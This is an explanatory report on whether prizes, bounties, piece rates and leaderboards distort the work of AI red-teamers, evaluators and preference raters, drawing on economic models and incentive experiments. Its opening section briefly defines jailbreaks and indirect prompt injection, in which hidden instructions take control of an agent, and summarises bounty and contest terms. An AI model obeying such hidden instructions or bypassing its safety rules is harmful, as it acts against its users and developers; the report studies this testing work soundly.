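# Do prizes and rankings distort the work of red-teamers and human raters?

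## How are red-teamers, evaluators and raters paid and ranked?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI), particularly the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, pay people to attack their models, test them and judge their answers. Some of this work resembles hourly contract work, while some is more like a sport, with prize pools, seasons and rankings. The form of payment matters because companies can rarely check all of the work, and people who are paid for only one part of a job have a reason to neglect the rest.

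### What the buyer wants

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make an AI system misbehave so that its developer can fix the faults. The term comes from military simulations, and computer security adopted it before AI did. A red-teamer may look for a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules. The target may also be an agent, a model that reads email, browses the web or runs code on a user's behalf. An attacker can take control of an agent by hiding instructions in the material it reads. Several recent contests have centered on this attack, which is called indirect prompt injection.

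In *Using Market Design to Improve Red Teaming of Generative AI Models*, an April 2024 policy brief, the economists Rehse, Valet and Walter treat red-teaming as the production of information and propose that rewards rise with a fault's potential harm and its novelty. This would encourage people to look for serious faults and to search in different places, since rediscovering a known fault would earn little. They also want red-teaming to measure how much money or skill it takes to draw out a given kind of bad behavior in a given setting. NIST, the US standards agency, similarly sees competitions as a way to assess how well AI systems hold up under attack. The aims of finding faults and measuring difficulty can conflict. A developer that wants a list of faults to fix will gladly pay for one strange and severe failure, while a regulator that wants to know how hard a model is to break needs many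 comparable attempts.

Evaluators write tests and grade the results. Buyers of test questions need correct answer keys, because a wrong key marks a right answer as a failure. Grading red-team findings takes judgment, because made-up facts that are harmless in a short story are harmful in political news. Someone has to decide whether an output is a fault in its context and how bad it is. Rehse and colleagues give this job to separate "validators", and note that developers' internal exercises have typically let red-teamers evaluate their own success.

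In preference labeling, people called raters say which of two or more model answers is better, usually so that a developer can train the model on their choices. Lambert's textbook on the training method, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a typical task in which the rater reads two answers to the same prompt and marks a point on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Developers often buy these judgments through vendors. In Lambert's example, a smaller contract costs about $500,000, the vendor delivers weekly batches over about six weeks, and the buyer expects to throw out a larger share of the early batches than of the later ones. The buyer is paying for raters to read both answers and weigh them carefully against long, detailed instructions.

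### The forms of reward

Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) conducted the broadest survey of the terms red-teamers work under, in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. They collected 228 works on AI red-teaming, 38 on manual exercises and 190 on automated methods, and compared the instructions along thirteen dimensions. These include incentives, the length of the instructions, how narrowly they name a risk, whether they define harm, who may take part and how long the work lasts. Practice varies on all of them. Some organizers recruited crowdworkers for half an hour, and others gave experts two weeks. Fifteen of the manual exercises involved fewer than 100 red-teamers, while one public contest drew at least 1,000.

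The review by Feffer and colleagues does not show what red-teamers stood to gain in most of the manual exercises it covers. It lists 12 of the 38 manual works as offering money and 2 as offering something else, and it has no entry for the other 24. Those 24 may well have paid people. The review relied on public reports, some of which mention red-teaming without describing the instructions.

Hourly pay is the simplest arrangement. *Incentive Structures*, by Mercor, which supplies annotators to AI labs, advises customers to start with it. Mercor reports that many of the top labs it works with have adopted it. One 2026 study in the Feffer review paid cybersecurity professionals $2,000 for ten hours of work.

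Under a piece rate, workers earn a set amount for each completed task, such as a prompt-response pair. The closest dated example in the Feffer review is a 2026 exercise at KAIST, a South Korean university, where participants received $38 to look for stereotypes in chatbot answers during a session of less than an hour.

Some red-teamers earn bonuses for results. In *IH-Challenge* (2026), OpenAI researchers asked 127 remote workers in the United States to attack versions of one of the company's models. Each worker took on ten different pairings of a system and a type of task. On top of base pay, the researchers funded a bonus pool for successful attacks on each pairing, with $30 for every worker assigned to it. Most pairings had 17 workers, so the pool was usually $510.

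A bounty program pays outsiders for each accepted finding. *FLARE-AI* (2026) lists bounty programs for AI at Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, and warns that they leave gaps in the range of risks they cover. OpenAI's bug bounty had such a gap when it opened in 2023, because it excluded the model's own behavior. The company's reason, quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*, was that safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed."

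The company has since partly changed its approach. In March, OpenAI (2026) launched a Safety Bug Bounty. To qualify, an attack that hijacks an agent must work at least half the time. A jailbreak that only produces rude language earns nothing. SecurityWeek puts the top reward at $7,500, for severe and consistently reproducible problems submitted with suggested remedies. A private program covers jailbreaks that could help someone misuse biology. In July, OpenAI (2026) doubled that program's main reward from $25,000 to $50,000. The reward is for a universal jailbreak, one that defeats a biosafety challenge fixed in advance, and participants must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement.

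Rewards for conventional security holes are higher. OpenAI now offers up to $100,000, before bonuses, for an exceptional critical finding, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026). The bonuses include a multiplier for high-quality reports and a five-tier loyalty scheme.

In a contest, prizes depend on how a person's results compare with others'; economists call this a tournament. CrowdStrike's *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an online game that the security company announced on August 31, has a prize pool of $100,000 and is open to "anyone who can type". The size of a prize pool is a poor guide to what a typical entrant can expect to win. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) paid $8,000 for first place in the contest they describe in *The Attacker Moves Second*, $3,500 for second and $1,500 for third, falling to $250 for seventh. The winner received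 55% of the money awarded by rank. They also paid $200 on each challenge for the shortest successful prompt, and a rival could "steal" that prize with a shorter one.

Larger contests have several sponsors. The UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind funded the $171,800 prize pool for the *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, which ran for four weeks in March and April 2025. Gray Swan, a company that hosts red-teaming contests, ran the event and brought in judges from the British and American government AI institutes. A post promoting it, *Gray Swan AI's Biggest AI Jailbreaking Arena Yet!*, advertised rewards for speed and quantity. Such events have become routine. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds of Gray Swan's indirect prompt injection contest between late 2025 and August 2026.

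A leaderboard is a public ranking of participants by score, with or without prize money. Even without a prize, a high rank may help participants later, so they may care about it for reasons other than money. Gray Swan releases new challenges on its *Proving Ground* every Wednesday and promises participants professional recognition and a track record that "gets you hired for high-paying security engagements." This is an organizer's pitch to possible entrants, and confirming it would require hiring data.

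Finally, organizers appeal to the public benefit. OpenAI's July invitation to its biology program asks researchers to "help us make frontier AI safer", and the KAIST exercise offered the sense of contributing to a good cause alongside the $38. Programs often combine rewards in this way, which makes it hard to tell which reward produced the result.

### Why quality is hard to observe

A red-teamer who finds a fault can show it, but when one overlooks a fault, the report looks the same as if the fault did not exist. Rehse and colleagues point out that testing can never completely rule out unwanted behavior because there are so many possible prompts. Feffer and colleagues add that an exercise cannot certify the absence of harms that the testers were not told to look for. A short list of findings may therefore reflect a sound model, a lazy team or a narrow brief.

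The person who writes a test question usually writes its answer key too. When the question is hard and in a specialist field, few other people can tell whether the key is right, and the buyer often can't.

Preference ratings have no answer key. Lambert stresses that the chosen answer is often not correct in any absolute sense; it is only better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong. Two careful raters can disagree, and a careless rater who always picks the longer answer produces a record much like that of an honest one, especially since raters in general tend to favor length. Buyers can mix in gold questions, which have known answers, but these test raters only on cases clear enough to have one.

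Buyers therefore pay for what they can count: hours, completed comparisons, successful attacks and accepted questions. They also need unscored work, such as reading the instructions twice, trying an unpromising line of attack or admitting that two answers are equally good.

### Four possible distortions

Here, a distortion is a change that the reward causes in the work, making the work less useful to the buyer than another way of spending the same money. Distortions can take several forms, which require different evidence.

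The main criticism of piece rates is that people may take less care. Mercor says annotators paid by the task rush through the instructions, take shortcuts and do the minimum that keeps them out of trouble. It concedes that hourly pay gives people no reason to work quickly.

They may also search more narrowly. Mercor expects workers on piece rates to skip long or difficult items, leaving too many easy ones in the finished data. Scoring rules can also narrow the search in red-teaming. One contest in the Feffer review gave no points to attacks that took more than a set number of conversational turns, so contestants had little reason to explore faults that emerge slowly. But narrowness alone doesn't prove distortion. OpenAI's biology bounty is narrow because the company is looking for one particular kind of failure.

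Rewarding findings can attract inflated or false ones. The risk is greatest where red-teamers grade themselves, and one defense is OpenAI's requirement that a hijack work half the time. Ordinary software security has had a related problem. After a flood of AI-generated reports, GitHub, which hosts software projects, split its bug bounty program into a public and a private scheme (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*).

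GitHub's response is also relevant to who takes part. Large open prizes may attract skilled people whom no developer would have thought to hire. They may also attract people who submit in bulk and hope something wins, or put off experts who will not work for a small chance of payment. If the mix of participants changes, the average quality of the work can fall even though no individual has become less careful. A remedy aimed at carelessness would then not address the cause.

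Testing each of these claims requires a comparison. Comparing a reward with no reward shows whether the money changed anything. Comparing it with flat pay at the same total cost is a harder test, because it separates the effect of tying pay to results from the effect of paying more. Researchers can also compare two rules, such as a prize for the most successful attacks and a prize for the most novel one. Much of the available material lacks any of these comparisons. The workers in *IH-Challenge* made more attempts per task against the hardened model than against the ordinary one, and still succeeded less often. But the bounty applied throughout, so the result cannot show how hard they would have tried without it. Feffer and colleagues also ran simulations with AI attackers, but they varied the instructions and not the incentives.

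Mercor compares hourly pay with pay per task. Its reasons are plausible in places but untested, and it gives no measurements. It also has a stake in the answer, because it is describing its own product. Under the arrangement it favors, the vendor takes a fixed percentage of what the annotators earn. Mercor admits that this can tempt vendors to recommend people who are more qualified, and more expensive, than the job requires.

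Whether a bounty or a salaried team looks better can depend on the measure used. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $50,000 buys either 200 bounty reports, of which 20 describe real faults, or 12 reports from a salaried team, all of them real. The bounty's valid rate, the share of reports that describe a real fault, is only 10%, but it produces eight more reports of real faults. Whether it is the better purchase depends on the cost of triage, the work of checking which reports are real, new and serious, and on whether the 20 reports describe different faults or the same trick reworded.

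## Why might a reward for good work produce worse work?

Economic theory offers three main reasons why paying for good work might make it worse. A bonus can draw effort away from the parts of a job that nobody scores. It can also weaken a person's own wish to do the job well. Where pay depends on rank, some contestants have little reason to try hard, because another hour of work would hardly change their rank. The original models describe teachers, building contractors, volunteers and executives, but they are general enough to apply to red-teamers and raters.

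### Effort moves to the scored work

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses a dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill the basic skills on the tests. Both sides could be right, because pay affects both how hard people work and how they divide their effort. In the multitask problem, people move effort from valuable work that nobody measures to work that the buyer measures and pays for.

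Whether a reward for good work produces worse work depends on how the tasks interact. Two tasks are substitutes if effort on one makes further effort on the other harder. For example, a red-teamer who spends the afternoon rewording a jailbreak that already works has less energy left to try an unfamiliar line of attack.

An example with invented numbers shows the mechanism. Suppose a red-teamer divides her effort between scored work, such as collecting successful attacks, and unscored work, such as trying new kinds of attack and explaining why they succeed. Call the amounts e₁ and e₂. Her effort costs her

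e₁²/2 + e₂²/2 + 0.5e₁e₂.

The squared terms make each extra unit of effort harder than the one before, and the last term makes the tasks substitutes. She also cares about the work itself, which is worth 6 to her per unit of effort on either task.

The worker adds effort to each task until the next unit costs her as much as it brings her. If she does e₁ units of scored work and e₂ units of unscored work, the next scored unit costs e₁ + 0.5e₂ and the next unscored unit costs e₂ + 0.5e₁. Without a bonus, each unit brings her 6, so both costs must equal 6 and e₁ = e₂ = 4. If the buyer adds a bonus of 3 for each scored unit, e₁ + 0.5e₂ must equal 9, while e₂ + 0.5e₁ must still equal 6. Scored work then rises to 8 units and unscored work falls to 2.

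Her total effort rises from 8 to 10 because she does four more units of scored work and two fewer of unscored work. A manager who looked only at her total effort would miss the drop in unscored work. If a unit of unscored work is worth more than twice as much as a unit of scored work, the buyer is worse off even before paying the bonus, which comes to 24. The buyer might recover up to 18 of that by cutting her fixed pay, since the bonus leaves her 18 better off after counting the extra strain. A larger bonus shifts more of her effort to scored work, and at 6 per unit she stops doing unscored work.

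Holmstrom and Milgrom derive a formula for the best bonus when one of two tasks has no measure. With the costs above, it reduces to

best bonus = (B₁ − B₂/2) / (1 + 0.75rσ²).

Here B₁ and B₂ are what one more unit of scored and unscored work is worth to the buyer, r is the worker's aversion to risk, and σ² is the variance of the luck in her score. If both kinds of work are worth 6 per unit and she does not mind risk, the best bonus is 3, as in the example. If unscored work is worth twice as much as scored work, the best bonus is zero. The same bonus can therefore be ideal for one buyer and harmful to another, and a buyer can't tell which case it is in without knowing the value of the work it cannot measure. The bonus should also be smaller when the score is noisier, because the worker then bears more risk for the same incentive.

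In an extreme case, fixed pay is best even when the buyer has a good measure of part of the job. Holmström and Milgrom illustrate this with home remodeling. A homeowner can easily check whether the contractor finishes on time, but not whether he pays attention to detail. Suppose the job is worthless without that attention, and time spent on one aspect leaves less for the other. Any bonus for punctuality then pulls all his effort toward punctuality. Under a fixed fee he will still do some work, because people don't dislike all work, and he is willing to divide that work as the homeowner asks. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), written when Holmström shared the economics prize, applies the same reasoning to teachers, whose effort can be better balanced under a fixed salary.

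This gives some theoretical support to Mercor's advice to pay annotators by the hour, but the support depends on what people do when nobody rewards them. A rater who takes some pride in the work may read both answers carefully for an hourly wage. If a rater will do only the minimum, the buyer has little unscored work to lose by rewarding the scored work.

Effort on one task may also make the other easier. If learning the instructions thoroughly makes a rater faster on the scored items and better on the unscored ones, a bonus for the scored items can improve both. If the last term of the cost in the example is changed from +0.5e₁e₂ to −0.5e₁e₂, effort starts at 12 on each task, and the bonus of 3 raises it to 16 on the scored task and 14 on the unscored one. Buyers therefore can't predict harm without knowing whether scored and unscored work compete for the same effort.

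People can also put effort into raising their score rather than improving their work. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a ninth-grade teacher in South Carolina who gave students the answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating. Similarly, a red-teamer who submits one jailbreak in five wordings raises her count without teaching the developer anything more.

### What workers infer from a reward

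In the example above, the red-teamer's own motive stayed at 6 whatever the buyer paid. Crowding out is a fall in that motive caused by the reward. Psychologists had reported it since the 1970s, and Bénabou and Tirole (2003), in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation*, asked why a reward would make a rational person less motivated. In their model, the person offering the reward knows something about the task that the worker does not. The worker can therefore read a generous bonus as a bad sign about the task, because employers have less need to offer one for work that people would gladly do anyway.

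The worker in the model accepts a task if

θ(V + b) ≥ ĉ,

where θ is her chance of success, V is what success is worth to her apart from the money, b is the bonus for success, and ĉ is what she expects the effort to cost her. A bonus raises the left side. But it also raises ĉ, because she treats its size as evidence about the task.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that success is certain, a rater values it at 10 and she expects the effort to cost her 8. She would do the task without a bonus. When the buyer offers a bonus of 5, she concludes that the work must be more tedious than it looked and raises her estimate of the cost to 13. She still accepts, because success and the bonus are together worth 15 to her. The next month the buyer withdraws the bonus, and she declines, because success alone is worth only 10. In the equilibria that Bénabou and Tirole study, larger bonuses make people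 more willing to work now but lower their opinion of the task, and that opinion stays low afterward.

Bénabou and Tirole answer the objection that a worker will learn how tedious the task is by doing it. They argue that some things stay hidden for a long time, such as whether success will eventually bring any benefit. This fits preference labeling rather well, because a rater soon learns whether comparing answers is dull but may never learn whether her careful choices improved the model.

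A worker may also take a bonus as a sign that the buyer doubts her ability. In one version of the model, buyers offer only a fixed payment to workers they think highly of and only a bonus to workers they rate less highly, so an able worker can read her fixed payment as a sign of confidence.

These effects occur only if the buyer knows something relevant that the worker doesn't, and is more tempted to offer a bonus when the task is unpleasant or the worker is weak. The terms of a public bounty are the same for everyone, so a bounty hunter can't infer anything about their own talent from them, though they may still infer something about the difficulty of the target. A reward can also increase motivation, an effect called crowding in. If a developer sends an unexpected payment after an excellent report, the red-teamer learns that the work was good and that somebody noticed.

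Rewards can also change how the work looks to other people. Bénabou and Tirole (2006), in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, consider people who do something for the public good, such as giving blood, partly because they want others to think well of them. Each person contributes up to the point where

cost of a little more = concern for the cause + value of the extra pay + gain in reputation.

When nobody pays, a large contribution is good evidence of public spirit. Once money enters, the contributor may simply like money. In the simplest version of the model, the weight that an observer gives to a contribution as evidence of public spirit is

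1 / (1 + y²s²),

where y is the rate of pay and s is how much people vary in their love of money compared with how much they vary in public spirit. The weight is 1 when y is zero. If s is 1, a pay rate of 1 cuts it to a half, and a rate of 2 cuts it to a fifth.

The loss of reputation can outweigh the value of the pay. If people care enough about how they look, total contributions fall over a range of rewards and recover only when the pay becomes large. The reward also attracts people who care about money and drives off some who care about the cause. This matters most for red-teamers who already test models unpaid, out of curiosity or concern. Some of them might stop if a developer introduced a small bounty.

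Bénabou and Tirole's model can apply to raters who already work for pay, as most do. They point out that when people give up earnings to take part, the critical rate is the one that just covers the value of their time, not zero. A professional who accepts a modest fee to help test a medical chatbot may still see herself as doing a good deed, but she might not if the fee were well above her usual rate. The model also works for people whom nobody is watching, if they judge their own character by what they have done. What the work shows about their character seems much less likely to matter to people who label data mainly to pay the rent.

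Public recognition has a similar weakness. Making good deeds more visible generally encourages them, because people have more reputation to gain. But some people care more about their image than others do, so observers start to suspect that contributors are acting for show. Dropping the prizes from a leaderboard removes the suspicion of greed, but observers may still think contributors are vain. That may not matter if the leaderboard measures skill, since a high rank is impressive whatever the motive.

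### Prizes for rank

Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, analyzed the simplest contest, in which two equally able people compete for a winner's prize and a loser's prize. Each person's result is effort plus luck, and the better result wins. They show that both contestants choose the effort e at which

c′(e) = ΔW · g(0).

The left side, c′(e), is the marginal cost of effort, meaning the added burden on the contestant of a little more effort. ΔW is the gap between the prizes. The last term, g(0), is a probability density that measures how likely the two contestants' luck is to almost cancel out, per unit of score.

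The condition comes from working out when extra effort is worthwhile. Extra effort usually changes nothing, because the contestant would have won or lost anyway. It matters only when the contest is close enough for it to turn a loss into a win. If two contestants make equal effort, the contest is that close only when their luck is nearly equal, and g(0) measures how often that happens. Multiplying g(0) by the prize gap gives the expected benefit of a little more effort, and each contestant works harder until that benefit no longer outweighs the burden of the added effort.

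If luck is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, then g(0) = 1/(2σ√π). If the cost of effort is e²/2, so that its marginal cost is e, and the prize gap is 100, each contestant chooses an effort of about 5.6 when σ = 5. When σ = 10, effort falls to about 2.8 because luck decides more of the contests. Doubling the prize gap would restore the original effort. Raising both prizes by the same amount would not change effort, but would make the contest more attractive to enter.

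None of this makes contests worse than other rewards. Lazear and Rosen find that when workers don't mind risk, a contest with the right prize gap produces the same effort as the best piece rate. Contests can also be cheaper to run, since it is often easier to see who did better than to measure how well each person did.

Contests also protect people from luck that they all share. Everyone in a red-teaming contest may attack the same models. If those models turn out to be very hard to break, everyone would earn less under pay per success, but their ranking could stay the same. Green and Stokey (1983) show in *A Comparison of Tournaments and Contracts* that the best individual contracts outperform the best contest when there is no shared luck, but the contest does better when shared luck varies widely enough.

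Contests work less well when contestants differ in ability. Suppose σ is 5 for each person and one of them expects to finish 10 points ahead. Extra effort by either person is about 37% as likely to decide the contest as it would be between equals, so both have reason to ease off. Lazear and Rosen show that if each ability group had its own contest, with prizes suited to that group, everyone would rather join the stronger group, so organizers need to select entrants by past performance or some other credential. CrowdStrike's open contest doesn't screen entrants this way, although an organizer looking for unknown talent may accept the drawbacks.

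Adding rivals can also weaken each contestant's incentive to work harder. With a single fixed prize and normally distributed luck, ten equal contestants each have about 55% as much incentive to add effort as two would. With a hundred contestants, the figure is about 9%. Several prizes can spread the incentive down the ranking, but the gaps between them still matter. In the contest that Nasr, Carlini and colleagues ran, the gap between first and second prize was by far the widest. *Prizes and Incentives in Elimination Tournaments* (Rosen, 1985) argues that knockout contests need such top-heavy prizes because finalists have no later rounds to play for and would otherwise have less reason to keep trying.

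In Lazear and Rosen's model, contestants choose only how hard to work. Real contestants can also choose how risky an approach to take, and they can neglect work that the ranking doesn't measure. A contest can therefore suffer from the multitask problem as well as from problems specific to contests.

### When rewards improve the work

The case for rewards starts with the fact that people do more of what pays. Lazear (1996), in *Performance Pay and Productivity*, studied Safelite, a company that installs car windows, as it moved workers from hourly wages to piece rates in 1994 and 1995. He estimated that output rose by 20% to 36%, depending on what he held constant. More than half of the gain came from the average worker producing more, and some of the rest came from keeping and hiring the most productive workers. Workers received about half of the increase in their own productivity as higher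 pay.

In Lazear's model, a piece rate attracts skilled workers. An employer that pays by the hour usually sets a minimum standard, and able workers have no financial reason to exceed it, so they may leave for a job that rewards their ability. A piece rate gives them a reason to stay and work harder. In *Performance Pay and Multidimensional Sorting*, Dohmen and Falk (2011) found that output was higher when pay varied with results, mostly because more productive people chose that kind of pay. The choice also depended on how willing people were to take risks and how highly they rated their own ability. A bounty may therefore attract confident risk-takers as well as skilled attackers.

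When Safelite introduced a piece rate, it kept roughly the old wage as a guaranteed minimum, presumably with the old minimum standard. Lazear shows that if some workers remain on the guarantee and others earn more through the piece rate, average ability must rise. If everyone moved to the piece rate, people too slow for the old job might join and lower the average. An open bounty resembles this second case, because people of any ability can submit a report and no one receives a guaranteed wage.

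Lazear considered his results a clear refutation of the claim that paying for performance reduces output. They are strong evidence about windshield installation, where the company could easily count how many each worker installed. But Lazear himself says they do not show that piece rates are good in general. Hourly pay may still be better where checking output is expensive or quality suffers, and both problems are more serious in preference labeling than in windshield installation.

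People also learn from rewards what the buyer values. A newcomer to red-teaming may not know whether a developer worries more about rude language or help with biological weapons, and the terms of OpenAI's bounties make that clear. In the multitask model, a bonus for scored work does harm because it redirects effort, but redirecting effort is the purpose of the bonus if people were working on the wrong things.

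### How to tell the explanations apart

The multitask problem and crowding out can look alike while a bonus is in force. The red-teamer in the earlier example made 4 units of effort on each task. If the bonus of 3 leaves her own motive at 6, she puts 8 units into scored work and 2 into unscored work. If the bonus also reduces her motive to 4.5, she puts in 7 and 1. Scored work rises and unscored work falls in both cases, so a buyer who did not know exactly how burdensome she finds effort on the two tasks could not tell which had happened.

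The difference appears when the bonus ends. If the multitask problem was the only cause, she returns to 4 units of effort on each task. If her motive remains at 4.5, she puts only 3 units into each, so even the scored work is worse than before the buyer offered the bonus. An experiment therefore needs to measure both kinds of work before, during and after the bonus, and to include a comparison group that never gets it, since people may tire of the work over the same period.

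Asking people how interesting they find the task also helps because, as Bénabou and Tirole note, the multitask problem cannot explain why people report less interest after a reward. But a full recovery after the reward ends would not rule out every kind of crowding out. In the 2006 model, people's underlying values do not change, so those who stayed away because the money spoiled their image might return once it is gone.

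The effects of a contest should change with the gap between prizes, the amount of luck and the number of rivals, even if the task and its scoring stay the same. A researcher could test this by keeping the total prize money fixed and varying how equally it is divided, or by randomly assigning people to groups of two or twenty. Under a piece rate, group size would not affect anyone's pay. If unscored work suffers equally under a piece rate and a contest, the likely cause is the scoring rule they share.

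Comparing jobs that already have bonuses with jobs that don't can be seriously misleading, because buyers have most reason to offer bonuses where people would otherwise be least willing to work. Bénabou and Tirole point out that an observer who compares such jobs may find less effort where bonuses are higher and conclude that the bonuses discouraged people, even if every bonus raised effort. Researchers can avoid this error by assigning the reward at random. They should also follow the same people throughout and record who drops out, so that they don't mistake a change in who takes part for a change in how hard people try.

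## Does money weaken the motive to work carefully?

Experiments give little evidence that money generally makes people careless. They give more reason to worry about very small payments and about the period after payments end, though many of the studies are small and few measured care directly. None of the experiments below involved red-teamers or preference raters. The closest comparison is with academic journal referees, who judge other people's work for editors who can't easily tell how closely they read it.

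### Very small payments

In *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) gave 160 students at the University of Haifa 45 minutes to answer 50 questions from a psychometric test. They chose questions on which success depended mostly on effort. Every student received 60 shekels, then about $17, for taking part. Forty students got no bonus, and three other groups of 40 earned a bonus for each correct answer. The smallest bonus was a tenth of a shekel, or about 3 cents.

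| Bonus per correct answer | Average correct answers | Students with none correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4 | 4 of 40 |
| 0.1 shekel | 23.1 | 8 of 40 |
| 1 shekel | 34.7 | 0 of 40 |
| 3 shekels | 34.1 | 0 of 40 |

Students with the smallest bonus, 3 cents, did worse than students with no bonus, while larger bonuses helped. The evidence that the 3-cent bonus did harm is weaker than the result's fame suggests. If that bonus made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear by chance about 9% of the time, which is above the 5% threshold researchers usually use.

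Much of the gap between the smallest bonus and no bonus came from students who barely tried. Eleven students on the smallest bonus gave fewer than 16 correct answers, compared with six on no bonus. Among students who reached 16, the averages were 30.7 with the smallest bonus and 33.1 with none, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Rydval and Ortmann reanalyzed the scores in *How financial incentives and cognitive abilities affect task performance in laboratory settings* and concluded that some students on the smallest bonus had refused to perform. They also argue that ability mattered at least as much as pay. The middle student on the 1-shekel bonus beat the middle student on the smallest bonus by 13 answers, but 13 answers also separated the top and bottom quarters within the 1-shekel group. They assume that students on the same bonus tried about equally hard. If they are right,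 a buyer may gain as much from choosing able people as from adjusting the bonus.

Gneezy and Rustichini found a similar pattern outside the laboratory. On Israel's "donation days", high-school students go from door to door in pairs to collect for a charity. Thirty pairs heard only a talk about the importance of the cause, and they collected 239 shekels on average. Another thirty heard the talk and could also keep a sum equal to 1% of what they collected. They averaged 154 shekels. With a 10% reward, the average was 219, which was still no better than the talk alone. Nine pairs in the 1% group collected nothing, compared with three in the group with no reward. Here too, the drop under the small reward is statistically significant only at the looser 10% level.

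Gneezy and Rustichini think that any mention of money makes people see a task as a transaction and judge whether the pay is fair. The test-takers with no bonus had already received $17, so the experiment compares flat pay with flat pay plus a bonus, which is close to the choice facing someone who employs raters. However, the 1-shekel bonus raised total pay by 58% and scores by 22%, and nobody tested whether spending the same money on a higher flat fee would have raised scores as much.

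Employers may not expect a small bonus to lower performance. Gneezy and Rustichini asked 53 other students to act as employers, who would earn 1 shekel for each answer a test-taker got right. They could pay the test-taker a tenth of that as a bonus or keep it all. Forty-six chose to pay the bonus, which, judging by the main experiment, would have lowered the score and cost them money.

### After the payment stops

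Older psychology experiments looked at what people do after a reward is removed. In a 1971 study, which Gneezy and Rustichini describe, Edward Deci had college students play with a puzzle in three sessions. In the second session, some earned money for solving it. When everyone could play freely again, the students who had earned money spent less time on the puzzle than the others.

*A Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards on Intrinsic Motivation* (Deci, Koestner and Ryan, 1999) combined the results of 128 studies. Rewards for good performance reduced the time or effort that people later freely chose to give the task by 0.28 standard deviations (a measure of how much people vary), which would put the average rewarded person below about 61% of the unrewarded ones. Rewards for completing the task reduced it by 0.36, while praise increased it by 0.33.

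These are modest effects on whether people return to a task for pleasure, and they do not show that people do the task badly. Someone who puts a puzzle down sooner may have solved it just as carefully, and a rater who never compares chatbot answers in her free time may still be excellent at her job.

*Do Monetary Incentives Undermine Performance on Intrinsically Enjoyable Tasks?* (Esteves-Sorenson and Broce, 2022) reviewed more than 100 earlier tests and found none that reported time, output and productivity together, although the three can change in different directions. If people spend less time on a task once payment stops but finish just as much, a researcher who looks only at time will conclude that payment did harm, while one who looks at productivity will find an improvement. The typical test also had only about 15 people per group, too few to measure an effect of this size with any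 precision.

They then ran their own version, in which volunteers tasted and rated cookies for what looked like ordinary market research. The volunteers had signed up for no reward except more cookies. At the start of the first session, some learned that they would earn 75 cents per cookie rated. Esteves-Sorenson told Madrian in *If You Pay a Mouse To Eat a Cookie* that the paid group rated 62% more cookies than the unpaid group and worked 29% faster. When the money stopped in the second session, they still rated slightly more cookies than the unpaid group and worked faster. People who knew from the outset that the pay would last only one session did no worse.

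After the payments ended unexpectedly, the ratings seem to have been sloppier than those of people who had never earned anything. Esteves-Sorenson calls the evidence suggestive and thinks people may have lost morale or retaliated. A buyer who counted only completed ratings would have missed the difference. This result is the closest to preference labeling, because people recorded opinions that nobody could mark as right or wrong.

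*High-Powered Performance Pay and Crowding out of Non-Monetary Motives* (Huffman and Bognanno, 2018) tested people who, unlike the volunteer cookie tasters, were already working for a wage. A marketing agency hired 39 workers at $18 an hour to promote a mobile payment service at a street festival. Their job was to persuade passers-by to register with the company by text message. After about an hour, the researchers told 20 of the workers that they would earn an extra $5 for each registration, for the next hour only. The other 19 continued to earn just the hourly wage.

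The bonus raised output while it lasted. Afterward, the output of the workers who had received it gradually fell below that of the others. Tiredness could explain this, but a follow-up survey found little sign of it. Some workers said they felt less motivated, though a minority said they felt more motivated. In an exploratory analysis, the pattern was strongest among workers who scored high on conscientiousness.

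This is thin evidence, because the study covered only 39 people over one afternoon. The two groups also worked different stretches of the street, so Huffman and Bognanno have to assume that the supply of willing customers changed in the same way in both places. Still, the setting is somewhat like rating work, because the agency could not see how many sign-ups each worker obtained and workers could easily disappear into the crowd. The sign-ups also turned out to be a poor measure of value, since only six of the people who registered had opened a payment account six weeks later.

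The cookie and festival experiments found different effects on output after a bonus ended. The festival workers had to approach strangers for hours, while the tasters had a pleasant task and little reason to stop. One guess is that people can keep up the quantity of pleasant work more easily than its quality. Both results suggest that buyers should check the work after they withdraw a bonus as well as while they are paying it.

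### Quantity and quality

In *Intrinsic Motivation and Extrinsic Incentives Jointly Predict Performance*, Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford (2014) asked whether enjoyment and money predict different aspects of performance. They pooled 183 samples covering 212,468 people at school, at work and in physical activities. People who enjoyed or valued a task for its own sake tended to do it better. The correlation was 0.35 when studies measured quality and 0.26 when they measured quantity, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

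They then estimated how well people's own motivation and incentives each predict performance, controlling for the other. For quantity, incentives had a weight of 0.33 and motivation had a weight of 0.24. For quality, incentives had a weight of only 0.06, compared with 0.35 for motivation.

This is the most striking evidence that money does more to increase how much work people do than how carefully they do it, but it has weaknesses. Cerasoli and colleagues took their figures on incentives from a 1998 meta-analysis by Jenkins and colleagues and combined them with their own figures on motivation, so the two sets describe different people doing different tasks. The figures on motivation are correlations, and they may partly reflect people enjoying a job because they do it well. Some of the correlation may also come from people rating themselves too generously, since it was stronger when they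 rated their own performance (0.37) than when someone else did (0.26).

A weight of 0.06 means that whether people had an incentive barely predicted the quality of their work. It doesn't show that money damages quality. The weight could be this low because most of the incentives rewarded volume, or because people were already working as well as they could.

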